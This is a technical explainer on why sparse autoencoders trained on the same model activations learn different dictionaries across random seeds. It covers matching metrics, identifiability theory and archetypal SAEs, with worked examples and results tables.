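# Training sparse autoencoders to learn the same dictionary in every run

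## Why two training runs give different dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. When a language or vision model processes an input, each layer produces a vector of numbers, its activations. In a small model such as GPT-2 Small, the vector has 768 coordinates for every token of text. A coordinate rarely has a single meaning, because it may respond to several unrelated concepts. The SAE describes the whole vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned list of thousands. If training goes well, one direction might correspond to percent signs and another to golden retrievers.

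The learned list of directions is the dictionary, and each direction is an atom. People who work with SAEs spend a lot of effort labelling atoms, tracing circuits through them and adjusting them to steer a model's behaviour. Much of this work assumes that retraining the SAE would produce about the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, showed that it often does not, even when the two runs use the same data and differ only in random seed. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that whoever retrains an SAE therefore has to do the labelling again.

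### The autoencoder and its loss

Write $x$ for an activation vector with $d$ coordinates. An SAE with $m$ latents (hidden units), where $m$ is usually several times $d$, computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation, the encoder, turns $x$ into a code $z$ with one number per latent, and the nonlinear function $\sigma$ sets nearly all of those numbers to zero. The second equation, the decoder, multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's atom, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The ratio $m/d$ is the expansion factor, so 12,288 latents on 768-dimensional activations make a 16× dictionary.

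Training minimizes a loss with two terms:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second penalizes codes that use too many latents. In the older design, $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and $S$ is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute activations. A larger $\lambda$ makes the codes sparser but the reconstruction worse. Without a constraint on atom length, training could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling the length of every atom. The standard recipe prevents this by fixing each atom's length at one.

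A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, so there is no $\lambda$ to tune. It keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs for each input and zeroes the rest, which fixes the sparsity in advance. Variants relax the fixed count per input. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, and JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold.

Two numbers describe how well the result works. Sparsity is L0, the average number of active latents per input. Reconstruction is the explained variance,

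$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n \|x_n - \hat{x}_n\|^2}{\sum_n \|x_n - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation, so that an SAE which always outputs the mean scores zero. The two pull against each other, and a claim that some method makes runs agree means little until both are on the table. It also helps to know how much of the dictionary is in use. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, count a latent as dead if it fires on fewer than one input in a million, and they count duplicate atoms, which point in nearly the same direction as another atom of the same dictionary. Duplicates can flatter an agreement score. In one of their tests, a dictionary with thousands of duplicates outscored one with almost none.

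### What the seed changes

Training an SAE starts from random weights and improves them in small steps, each computed from one batch of activations. The initial weights and the order of the batches are both random, and papers that compare "different seeds" do not all vary the same one. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, classified earlier work by which of the two it varied, partly by auditing published code. Paulo and Belrose, as well as Song and colleagues, changed the initial weights and kept the batches in the same order. In the experiments on archetypal SAEs, a variant that keeps its atoms inside the convex hull of the data, the batch order varied but the dictionary started from the same atoms in every run. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the seed controls both the initial weights and the batch order.

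Two runs that begin with the same dictionary agree perfectly before the first update, so agreement at the end may just be left over from the start. Brzozowski and Chung use the word "stabilization" only when runs begin with different dictionaries and move toward a common one during training.

Researchers can also compare SAEs without knowing that they share a seed. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, and another group had matched latents between adjacent layers of those models with good results. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, and they think the good matches likely depend on that shared seed.

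### Comparing two dictionaries

The latents of an SAE have no natural order. Reordering them, with each encoder row kept with its atom, changes the weight matrices but not the function the SAE computes. Atom 5 of one run may therefore correspond to atom 9,000 of another, so comparing the two dictionaries requires matching their atoms first.

The usual procedure starts with the cosine between every atom $a_i$ of run A and every atom $b_j$ of run B: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest total. The average over that pairing is the matched cosine similarity,

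$$\frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \bigl|\cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})\bigr|.$$

Song and colleagues include the absolute value, which lets an atom match its own negative, but some others leave it out. Names and conventions also vary. Song and colleagues call the quantity PW-MCC, Choi and colleagues call it DCS, and Brzozowski and Chung report one minus the cosine, so lower is better. "MCC" refers to the codes in *Beyond SAEs* but to the atoms in *Position*.

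Instead of averaging, one can count the share of pairs whose cosine exceeds some threshold, most often 0.7. The two summaries can come apart, and three atoms are enough to see it. Suppose run A has learned the coordinate axes of a three-dimensional space, and run B has learned $b_1 = (0.99, 0.10, 0.10)$, $b_2 = (0.10, 0.99, 0.10)$ and $b_3 = (0.60, 0.74, 0.30)$. All of these have length one up to rounding, so each coordinate is itself a cosine:

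| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| $a_2$ | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| $a_3$ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The best pairing is the diagonal of the table, and its mean cosine is (0.99 + 0.99 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.76. The first two atoms match almost exactly, but $a_3$ has no counterpart in run B. Its highest cosine with any atom there is 0.30, because $b_3$ is mostly a blend of the first two axes. With the threshold at 0.7, two of the three atoms have a partner. If all three matched cosines were 0.76 instead, the mean would be the same, but every atom would have drifted somewhat and the share with a partner would be 100%.

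A method that needs less compute drops the one-to-one rule and matches each atom to its nearest neighbour in the other run. In the example, the result then depends on which run one starts from. Matching from A to B gives maximum similarities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.30, as before. Matching from B to A pairs $b_3$ with $a_2$ at 0.74, which passes the threshold even though $a_2$ is already matched to $b_2$, and the mean rises to 0.91.

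In large dictionaries the shortcut seems to do little harm. Paulo and Belrose found that the vast majority of latents get the same value either way, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sets of matched latents under the two rules overlap by about 98%. The shortcut also saves a lot of computing. The research group EleutherAI, in a blog post on an early form of the Paulo and Belrose result, said that one Hungarian matching between dictionaries of 131,000 latents takes 8 hours and more than 300 GB of memory.

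The definition of a match matters more. Paulo and Belrose match the encoder rows and the decoder atoms separately, and call a latent shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines reach 0.7. EleutherAI chose that threshold because it excludes over 99% of the latents whose two matchings disagree. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this strict count next to a looser one that requires only a nearest neighbour with a cosine above 0.7. It also filters out collapsed latents, whose own encoder and decoder directions barely align. These differences make percentages from different papers hard to compare. The best match for a random direction among 32,768 other random directions in 768 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.15, so 0.7 is far above chance.

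Two runs can learn the same atoms but activate them on different inputs. Code agreement measures this by keeping the pairing of the atoms, running both SAEs on the same inputs, and correlating the activations of each pair. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that similarity of atoms and similarity of activations place no limit on each other. Even among SAEs that reconstruct their inputs exactly, two latents can have identical atoms and never fire together, or perpendicular atoms and always fire together. For an example of the first case, suppose each run has two copies of one atom, one firing on half of the relevant inputs and the other on the rest. All the cosines are 1, so the matching may well pair each copy with one that fires on the other half. Real SAEs show a milder version of this mismatch. Choi and colleagues compared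 seven methods on CLIP, a vision model, with 16× dictionaries. MP-SAE, which picks atoms one at a time so that each explains some of the error left by the previous ones, came second in dictionary agreement with 0.694 and second to last in code agreement with 0.276.

### The finding that made the problem prominent

Paulo and Belrose trained their main pair of TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, the text used to train Pythia. Under the strict definition, the two runs shared 42% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose also trained SAEs on three other language models. Overlap was lowest for the largest model, Llama 3 8B, where SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward layer with different seeds, shared only 30% of their latents.

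The 30% figure comes from a TopK SAE, although Song and colleagues quote it for standard SAEs, and researchers still dispute which design is more sensitive to the seed. The exact level is also less certain than the direction. EleutherAI's post reported 53% for a pair of SAEs, while the paper reports 42% for a pair on the same Pythia layer and apparently of the same width. Neither explains the difference.

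The pattern of disagreement is more reliable. The matched cosines cluster in two groups, one high and one low, with few in between. Latents whose encoder and decoder matchings agree have an average cosine of 0.72, and the others average 0.33. So real dictionaries resemble the table above, with many near-exact matches and many atoms that have no partner. Adding more runs reduces the unmatched share only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of a run's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that approaches zero.

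Gerasimov and colleagues looked at the same split with many more runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$. For every latent of one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained an atom within cosine 0.7. The average was about 75%, but most latents recurred in either almost every run or almost none. The 75% is compatible with the 30% because the dictionaries were much smaller, the model was different, and the count used nearest neighbours among the atoms alone.

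Some unmatched latents score poorly when a language model tries to explain what they respond to, and latents that recur in more seeds get better explanations on average. But Paulo and Belrose also found unmatched latents with clear meanings. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicts its activity well, with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The latent it was paired with in the other run has a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and fires on characters inside longer words. So a single run probably misses interpretable latents that another run would have found. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a full list of the features the model uses.

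### Where the differences come from

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss being nonconvex. It has many separate local minima, and training tends to settle in one that it can reach from its starting point. Some of these minima differ only in the order of their latents, a harmless difference that the matching removes, but others are different dictionaries. In the version published at ICLR, Paulo and Belrose (2026) add that TopK is discontinuous, since a tiny change in the input can swap one active latent for another, and that this may increase the disagreement.

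This implies that several solutions exist, but not how they differ. One clue is how often a latent fires. In Paulo and Belrose's runs, the rarest latents were the ones with no counterpart in any other run. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that almost never recur fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for those that almost always do. A plausible explanation is that a dictionary of fixed size has room for only some of the many rare patterns in text, and the initial weights help determine which ones get an atom. However, a fair number of unmatched latents in the Pythia runs fired more often than the ones that every run shared.

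Gerasimov and colleagues offer a second explanation. The atoms that fail to recur individually still occupy much the same region of activation space in every run. Their effective dimension is 59 to 65% of the full number of dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable atoms, and the subspace found in one run is a good approximation to the subspace found in another. For example, any two non-parallel directions in a plane are enough to describe every point in it, so two runs may learn the same plane without sharing any atoms. When Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data with true features confined to a low-dimensional region, SAEs recovered the region but not the individual features.

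The two explanations call for different remedies. If one local minimum of the loss is clearly better than the rest, a better starting point or optimizer might bring every run to it. If several dictionaries fit the data equally well, better optimization won't make the runs agree, and something besides the data must determine which dictionary they learn. Song and colleagues take the more hopeful view, citing theorems that show only one dictionary is possible, up to the order and scale of its atoms, when the codes are sparse enough and the data varied enough.

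## When the data determine a single dictionary

A model is identifiable when the data and the model's assumptions allow only one setting of its parameters. No SAE is identifiable in that strict sense, because some changes to a dictionary make no difference to what the SAE computes. Let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the latents, and $D$ a diagonal matrix that multiplies each latent's activation by a non-zero constant. Leaving the bias aside, every code $z$ satisfies

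$$W_{\text{dec}}\,z = (W_{\text{dec}}D^{-1}P^{\top})(PD\,z).$$

The right-hand side has the same atoms in a different order and with different lengths, and its activations compensate exactly for these changes. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, therefore call a sparse coding of a dataset unique if every other coding that is at least as sparse differs from it only by some $P$ and $D$.

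Differences in the order and length of atoms are harmless, since the matched cosine similarity ignores both. A negative entry in $D$ flips an atom to its opposite and changes the sign of its activation, but most SAEs can't make that swap because they only allow positive activations. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, note that trained dictionaries often contain both an atom and something close to its opposite, which uses two latents for one line. If two runs still disagree after reordering, rescaling and flipping, they have found different directions.

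### The spark condition and the uniqueness theorem

Suppose a dictionary lets two different sparse codes produce the same reconstruction. Then even someone who knew the dictionary couldn't tell which code was the right one. The spark condition rules this out. A dictionary meets it at sparsity $k$ if, for any two codes $z$ and $z'$ with at most $k$ active latents each,

$$W_{\text{dec}}\,z = W_{\text{dec}}\,z' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad z = z'.$$

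The difference between two such codes involves at most $2k$ latents, so the condition holds exactly when no $2k$ atoms are linearly dependent. Equivalently, the dictionary's "spark", the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns, must exceed $2k$. Any $d+1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions are dependent, so $k$ can be at most $d/2$. Within that limit, random atoms meet the condition with probability one, even when they far outnumber the dimensions.

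Hillar and Sommer's theorem concerns data that really are sums of at most $k$ atoms from a dictionary of $m$ atoms that meets the spark condition. They construct a set of

$$N = k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

sparse codes with the following property. Take the data that the dictionary produces from these codes, and suppose another dictionary of $m$ atoms also reproduces them exactly with $k$ active latents. Then it is the same dictionary, up to order and scale. Only the original dictionary has to meet the spark condition. The version that Song and colleagues adapt assumes it for both, which is more than the theorem needs.

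The proof is mostly counting. There are $\binom{m}{k}$ ways to choose which $k$ latents are active, and the construction supplies $k\binom{m}{k}$ samples for each choice, with any $k$ of them linearly independent. A rival dictionary also has only $\binom{m}{k}$ choices, so for each original choice, it must use the same $k$ latents to code at least $k$ of the samples. Those $k$ samples span a $k$-dimensional subspace, so both dictionaries must have $k$ atoms that span it. Since this holds for every choice, the intersections of these subspaces determine the individual atoms. With $k = 2$, for example, the plane through atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane through atoms 1 and 3 in a single line, and atom 1 lies along it.

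### Whether TopK training meets the premises

Song and colleagues argue that training a TopK SAE pushes it toward the theorem's conditions, so two runs on the same data should end with the same dictionary. The sparsity condition is the easy one to meet, since TopK keeps at most $k$ latents active.

Zero reconstruction error is harder to achieve. Training reduces the error, but on real activations it stays well above zero. The GPT-2 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, explain 89% of the variance. The theorem covers only exact reconstruction, so two different dictionaries could each leave a different 11% of the variance unexplained.

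Song and colleagues derive the spark condition from what they call the round-trip property, which means that decoding any $k$-sparse code and encoding the result returns the original code. If two different codes had the same reconstruction, the encoder would have to return both for one input, which it can't do. They derive the property itself from zero error and the assumption that every possible $k$-sparse code occurs for some training input. They concede that nobody can verify this assumption on a finite dataset.

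An ordinary TopK encoder can't have the round-trip property when its latents outnumber the dimensions and $k$ is at least 2. If latent $i$ alone is active with strength $s$, the encoder must return exactly $s$ for every $s$, so the bias of latent $i$ must be zero and its encoder row must have dot product 1 with its atom. If latent $j$ is active as well, the encoder must still return $s$ for latent $i$, so the encoder row of latent $i$ must be perpendicular to atom $j$. This holds for every pair, so $W_{\text{enc}}W_{\text{dec}}$ must be the $m \times m$ identity matrix. That is impossible, because the identity has rank $m$, while the product passes through only $d$ dimensions and so has rank at most $d$, which is less than $m$. The learned atoms may well meet the spark condition anyway, as random atoms do, but the round-trip property can't be the reason.

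The remaining factor is the amount of data. The table compares Song and colleagues' toy experiment, which has 16 latents and $k = 3$, with the GPT-2 SAEs just mentioned.

| | Toy SAE | GPT-2 SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of active latents, $\binom{m}{k}$ | 560 | about $4 \times 10^{180}$ |
| Samples in the theorem, $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ | 940,800 | about $9 \times 10^{362}$ |
| Samples if drawn at random, $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ | 2,240 | about $2 \times 10^{182}$ |
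| Samples used in training | 50,000 | $10^9$ |

The toy data determine the dictionary, even though the experiment used only about a nineteenth of the 940,800 samples. That number comes from a construction that works for every dictionary at once. For one fixed dictionary, Hillar and Sommer prove that $k+1$ random samples per choice of active latents are enough with probability one (the third row of the table). The toy experiment therefore needs four samples for each of the 560 choices, and its 50,000 random samples give each choice about 89. The proof draws the activations uniformly between 0 and 1, while Song and colleagues drew them from a Gaussian, but this shouldn't change the result because the samples only need to avoid special alignments.

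No corpus for GPT-2 will ever come near even the smaller number. The data could still determine a single dictionary, because these sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer say the larger one has room for improvement. A billion tokens can contain only a tiny fraction of the $10^{180}$ combinations, and a theorem that covered only the combinations that occur would need far less data. Nelson and colleagues prove an approximate result of that kind, using a relaxed version of a condition called restricted isometry. The 2011 theorem doesn't apply to SAEs of this size, so it can't explain why real runs agree as much as they do, and their disagreements don't contradict it.

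### What happened in the toy experiment

Song and colleagues drew 16 random atoms in eight dimensions and built each data point from three randomly chosen atoms with Gaussian weights. They gave every SAE the correct number of latents, and the TopK SAE the correct $k$. The matched cosine similarity between learned and true atoms was 0.97 for the TopK SAE and 0.63 for the standard SAE, which uses a ReLU with an L1 penalty. Over five seeds, agreement between runs followed the same curve as recovery of the true atoms and ended at a similar value, which supports using agreement as a stand-in for recovery when the true atoms are unknown.

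The standard SAE's score of 0.63 is close to chance. By a rough estimate, two random sets of 16 directions in eight dimensions match at about 0.6, because there is so little room for them to be far apart. Since the data determine the dictionary here, the standard SAE's failure must come from its loss or its training.

The 0.97 result is evidence that TopK can find the right dictionary, though not quite in the way Song and colleagues describe. If the SAE reconstructed the toy data exactly, its atoms and codes would have to be the true ones, and its encoder would have to satisfy the matrix equation above, which has no solution. The SAE therefore came close to the true dictionary with some reconstruction error, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

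It is unclear how far this result extends beyond eight dimensions. Nelson and colleagues ran a similar test with 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions and no noise, and agreement between their ordinary TopK runs was only 0.61. Most of the disagreement seems to come from sign, because the true activations were positive or negative, while a normal TopK SAE can only produce positive ones. When Nelson and colleagues switched to a variant that keeps the largest activations in absolute value, agreement rose to 0.94. The encoder in Song and colleagues' proof also keeps the sign, and if their toy SAEs did too, that would explain much of the gap between the two results.

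The theorem also assumes that the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are true features, and nobody knows that number for a language model. Song and colleagues tested SAEs with too many latents and with too few. With 160 latents for 80 true features, the SAEs recovered the features well (0.95), but agreement between two runs was only 0.77. Several latents can fit the same feature about equally well, and the runs differ in which near-copies they learn. With 80 latents for 800 features, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60, because no run had enough latents to represent every feature.

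### Different atoms in the same plane

The counting proof relies on atoms appearing in many different combinations. Two dimensions are enough to see what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose run A has learned $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0, 1)$, and run B has learned the same pair rotated by 37 degrees, $b_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $b_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Then

$$(1, 2) = 1\,a_1 + 2\,a_2 = 2\,b_1 + 1\,b_2.$$

Both runs reconstruct this input perfectly, with two active latents and positive activations. The same is true of every input whose direction lies between $b_1$ and $a_2$. If all the data in this plane fall in that range, reconstruction error and a limit of two active latents can't distinguish the two dictionaries. An L1 penalty might favour one of them, depending on where in the range most inputs lie. For $(1, 2)$ the activations add up to 3 in both runs, but for $(0.8, 0.6)$ they add up to 1.4 in run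 A and 1 in run B.

An input that contains $a_1$ without $a_2$ would distinguish the two dictionaries. Run A codes this input, $(1, 0)$, with one latent. Run B would need $0.8\,b_1 - 0.6\,b_2$, but its activations can't be negative.

The matched cosines in this example are 0.8, so the usual threshold of 0.7 would count both atoms as shared. Matched cosines can be lower in larger subspaces. In four dimensions, a second set of perpendicular atoms can span the same space as the first while having a cosine of at most 0.5 with every atom in it.

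If both runs have the same dictionary, containing all four atoms, the input $(1, 2)$ still has two codes, one that uses the $a$ atoms and one that uses the $b$ atoms. The runs may therefore activate different latents for the same input. Any three of the four atoms are linearly dependent, so the dictionary fails the spark condition at $k = 2$.

Nelson and colleagues' impossibility theorem extends this to any $k$ of at least 2. They build a dictionary whose atoms all lie in one $k$-dimensional subspace. The first $k$ atoms are its coordinate axes, and two more lie in the plane of the last two axes. Any reconstruction the dictionary can produce can then be coded with the $k$ axes, or with the two extra atoms in place of the last two axes. So however much reconstruction error is allowed, for any continuous encoder there is another with the same error that activates different latents on some inputs.

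Nelson and colleagues say that this is well known in sparse coding, and the theorem claims only that such dictionaries exist. Their case is extreme, since with $k = 40$ it would put thousands of atoms in 40 dimensions, and the replacement codes may need negative activations. But it shows that two runs with the same dictionary can disagree on the codes even when no atom is duplicated. Their measurements on Pythia-160M are consistent with this. Two TopK runs with 4,096 latents had a matched cosine similarity of 0.81, but only about 40% of the latents active in either run on a given input were active in both. Some of that gap comes from atoms that don't match and some from the encoder, so it doesn't cleanly measure ambiguity in the codes.

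*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) examines what must hold at a local minimum of the L1 loss when the codes are free to be optimal, without assuming that the data come from a true dictionary. For each latent, Dorrell compares the angles between its atom and the other atoms with the activations the other latents take while that latent is off. If those activations still cover their full range, the latents are stable at any angle. If two latents are never off at the same time and their atoms point in similar directions, merging them can lower the loss. A dictionary must pass this test to be optimal, but several different dictionaries might pass it.

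### Runs that share a subspace but not its atoms

Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic dataset to test whether crowding in a small subspace could produce the split they saw in GPT-2. They placed 100 atoms in 32 dimensions, 80 in generic directions and 20 in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight atoms with equal weight, and they trained TopK SAEs on these data with several seeds. This dictionary violates the spark condition, which at $k = 8$ requires every set of 16 atoms to be linearly independent, because any three atoms in the plane are dependent.

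Every run recovered the 80 generic atoms almost perfectly. Latents in the crowded group reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time and matched the true atoms poorly. The subspaces these latents spanned were still more similar across runs than random subspaces. The pattern was the same for other dimensions of the crowded subspace and other values of $k$.

The result is probably more complicated than each run learning different axes for the same plane. In a plane, a quarter of all directions lie within 45 degrees of any given direction, which corresponds to the usual cosine threshold of about 0.7. If each run had scattered 20 atoms around the plane, nearly every atom would have matched one in the other runs by chance. So the learned atoms must point partly out of the plane, or only a few of them lie near it.

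The data also contained more information than the SAEs extracted. Gerasimov and colleagues took inputs on which exactly one unstable latent was active, added the reconstruction error back to that latent's atom, and clustered the resulting vectors. The cluster centres were much closer to the true atoms than the SAE's atoms were. This was possible because every atom entered the data with the same weight, whereas an SAE may use any weight, which gives it many more ways to fit the plane. The procedure did not work as a training method because it needed the number of hidden atoms in advance, and explained variance did not improve when they froze the corrected atoms and retrained the encoder.

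Gerasimov and colleagues present this as one mechanism that can make latents unstable and don't claim that it explains every unstable latent in a real model. Another reason for caution is that the unstable atoms in GPT-2 have an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500. A space that large has plenty of room for every set of 128 atoms to be linearly independent, which is all the spark condition requires at $k = 64$. The synthetic mechanism would operate there only if the region contained many smaller subspaces, each as crowded as the plane, and the similarity of the whole region across runs doesn't establish that.

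## Archetypal sparse autoencoders: keeping atoms inside the data's convex hull

An ordinary SAE can point an atom in any direction, including directions in which the model never produces an activation. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Archetypal SAE* that this freedom causes much of the disagreement between runs. They require every atom to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one. On the vision model DINOv2, their SAE reached a matched cosine similarity of 0.927 between runs, compared with 0.542 for a TopK SAE, and reconstructed the activations almost as well. But the archetypal runs all started from the same decoder, and in tests by Brzozowski and Chung, ordinary SAEs that shared a starting decoder agreed even more closely.

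### From archetypal analysis to a decoder

The idea comes from statistics. *Archetypal Analysis* (Cutler and Breiman, 1994) illustrates it with six head measurements of 200 Swiss soldiers, which the army wanted for designing face masks. Principal component analysis finds patterns that summarize such data efficiently, but the first four it found did not look like any possible head, and some had a negative distance between two points on the head.

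Cutler and Breiman wanted patterns that could be heads, so they required each pattern, or archetype, to be a mixture of soldiers. They also approximated each soldier by a mixture of archetypes. For data points $x_i$ and archetypes $a_j$,

$$a_j = \sum_i \beta_{ji}\,x_i, \qquad x_i \approx \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,a_j,$$

where all weights are non-negative and the weights in each mixture add up to one. The method chooses the weights that minimize the total squared error.

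The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their mixtures. A single archetype is best placed at the mean of the data. If there are several, the best ones can always lie on the boundary of the hull, because moving an archetype outward only adds to the points that the mixtures can reach. This makes archetypes sensitive to outliers. They can also depend on the starting points, which the algorithm chooses at random from the data before alternating between updates to the two sets of weights. Cutler and Breiman warn that starting points too close together can lead to a local optimum, so the hull constraint did not guarantee a single answer even in the original method.

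Fel and colleagues keep the rule for archetypes and leave the codes to the SAE's encoder. Stack the $n$ activations as the rows of a matrix $A$, and the $m$ atoms as the rows of $D$, which is the transpose of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Then

$$D = WA, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1.$$

Row $i$ of $W$ lists how much each activation contributes to atom $i$. The allowed rows form the simplex. The codes are non-negative but don't have to add up to one, so a reconstruction can be longer than any activation in the data.

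The trouble with this version is its size. DINOv2 produces more than 250 million activations in one pass over the ImageNet images, so with 3,840 latents, $W$ would have about a trillion entries. Fel and colleagues therefore run k-means, which groups the activations into clusters and replaces each cluster with its average, the centroid. With 32,000 centroids as the rows of a much smaller matrix $C$, the decoder becomes

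$$D = WC.$$

$W$ now has 123 million entries. That is manageable, though it is still 42 times as many as the ordinary decoder has.

Replacing $A$ with $C$ costs nothing if $C$ contains every corner of the data's hull, as Fel and colleagues prove. But k-means averages the corners away, and finding them all in 768 dimensions is not practical. Fel and colleagues tried four alternatives, including outlier detectors and a search for the hull's corners after reducing the data to ten dimensions. K-means still worked best. To make up for the smaller hull, they let each atom leave it by a limited distance:

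$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad \|\Lambda_i\|_2 \le \delta.$$

This is the relaxed archetypal SAE, or RA-SAE, and $\delta = 0$ gives the strict version, A-SAE. The freedom $\delta$ allows depends on the scale of the activations. If every coordinate has variance one, an activation with 768 coordinates has a typical length of about 28. A shift of 1, the default in the published code, can turn a vector of that length by about 2 degrees. Centroids are shorter than typical activations, so the same shift can turn them further.

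### One training step

The centroids stay fixed during training. The optimizer adjusts the encoder, $W$, and $\Lambda$, and its updates can break the constraints. Each step therefore begins by setting negative entries of $W$ to zero, dividing each row by its sum, and shortening any row of $\Lambda$ longer than $\delta$. The program then computes $D$, encodes and reconstructs the batch as usual, and backpropagates the loss. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to atom $i$, the gradient for the weight $W_{ij}$ is $g_i \cdot c_j$, and the gradient for $\Lambda_i$ is $g_i$.

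Take three centroids in two dimensions, $c_1 = (2, 0)$, $c_2 = (0, 2)$ and $c_3 = (-1, -1)$. An atom starts at $c_1$, so its weights are $(1, 0, 0)$. Suppose the input is $(2, 1)$ and this latent alone is active, with activation 1. The reconstruction is $(2, 0)$ and the squared error is 1. The gradient for the atom is $(0, -2)$, which gives gradients of 0, −4 and 2 for the three weights. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/16 changes the weights to $(1, 0.25, -0.125)$. The repair removes the negative weight and divides the rest by 1.25, which leaves $(0.8, 0.2, 0)$. The atom is now

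$$0.8\,c_1 + 0.2\,c_2 = (1.6,\ 0.4),$$

and with the activation unchanged the squared error falls to 0.52. In the relaxed version with $\delta = 0.1$, $\Lambda$ would also move, to $(0, 0.125)$. The repair would shorten it to $(0, 0.1)$, and the atom would end at $(1.6, 0.5)$.

An ordinary decoder with the same learning rate would have moved the atom only to $(2, 0.125)$, turning it by less than 4 degrees, compared with 14 degrees for the strict archetypal atom. The archetypal atom moves further because the centroids enter the calculation twice, once in the gradient for $W$ and again when the new weights multiply $C$.

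### What the hull rules out

The triangle formed by the three centroids contains the origin, so it contains atoms pointing in every direction. Some of these atoms may be short, but the SAE can compensate with larger activations.

The same is true of real data with a mean of zero. The average of the centroids, weighted by cluster size, equals the mean of the data, so the origin lies inside their hull as long as the centroids span the whole space. The atoms of any ordinary TopK SAE will then fit inside the hull if they are all shrunk by a large enough common factor. Scaling up the encoder by the same factor leaves the choice of the $k$ largest activations and the reconstruction unchanged. So on centered data, the hull constraint excludes no TopK solution, including the different dictionaries that separate runs might learn without it. The constraint might still affect which solution training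 reaches.

If the mean is far from zero, the hull may not contain the origin. The atoms must then stay within a cone around the mean, which excludes some directions. But Fel and colleagues state that they standardized each coordinate of their data, which would set the mean to zero.

Their paper also gives a theorem on stability. Let $D$ and $D'$ be archetypal dictionaries built from two datasets $A$ and $A'$ that differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Then

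$$\|D - D'\|_F \le \sqrt{m}\,\varepsilon + 2\sqrt{m}\,\min\bigl(\|A\|_F, \|A'\|_F\bigr),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For two runs on the same data, $\varepsilon$ is zero but the second term remains. It is enormous, since $\|A\|_F$ adds up the squared lengths of all the activations. No atom in the hull can be longer than the longest activation, so any two dictionaries in the hull satisfy the inequality, however little they resemble each other. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that runs will agree.

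Fel and colleagues also make an argument about the gradient. For a free decoder with codes $Z$, the update is proportional to $Z^{\top}A - Z^{\top}ZD$. The first term pulls atoms toward the data. The second depends on the current dictionary and so, early in training, on the random start, and they suggest that it lets atoms drift away from the data. This is a reasonable explanation of why free atoms depend on the seed, but an archetypal SAE passes the same gradient on to $W$, and the second term still depends on the starting dictionary.

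### Results on vision models

Fel and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of five vision models, DINOv2, SigLIP, ViT, ConvNeXt and ResNet50, for 50 passes over ImageNet. They built the RA-SAE on a TopK SAE so that both had the same sparsity, and they measured agreement across four runs. Their most detailed comparison uses DINOv2 with 2,000 latents at 90% sparsity, which presumably means about 200 active latents per input. It also includes Convex-NMF, an older factorization method that builds its atoms from data points, and Semi-NMF, another older method that leaves its atoms unconstrained.

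| | TopK SAE | RA-SAE | Semi-NMF | Convex-NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 89.52% | 89.34% | 67.43% | 55.48% |
| Matched cosine similarity | 0.542 | 0.927 | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| Distance to nearest activation | 0.551 | 0.060 | 0.430 | 0.087 |
| Coherence | 0.728 | 0.973 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
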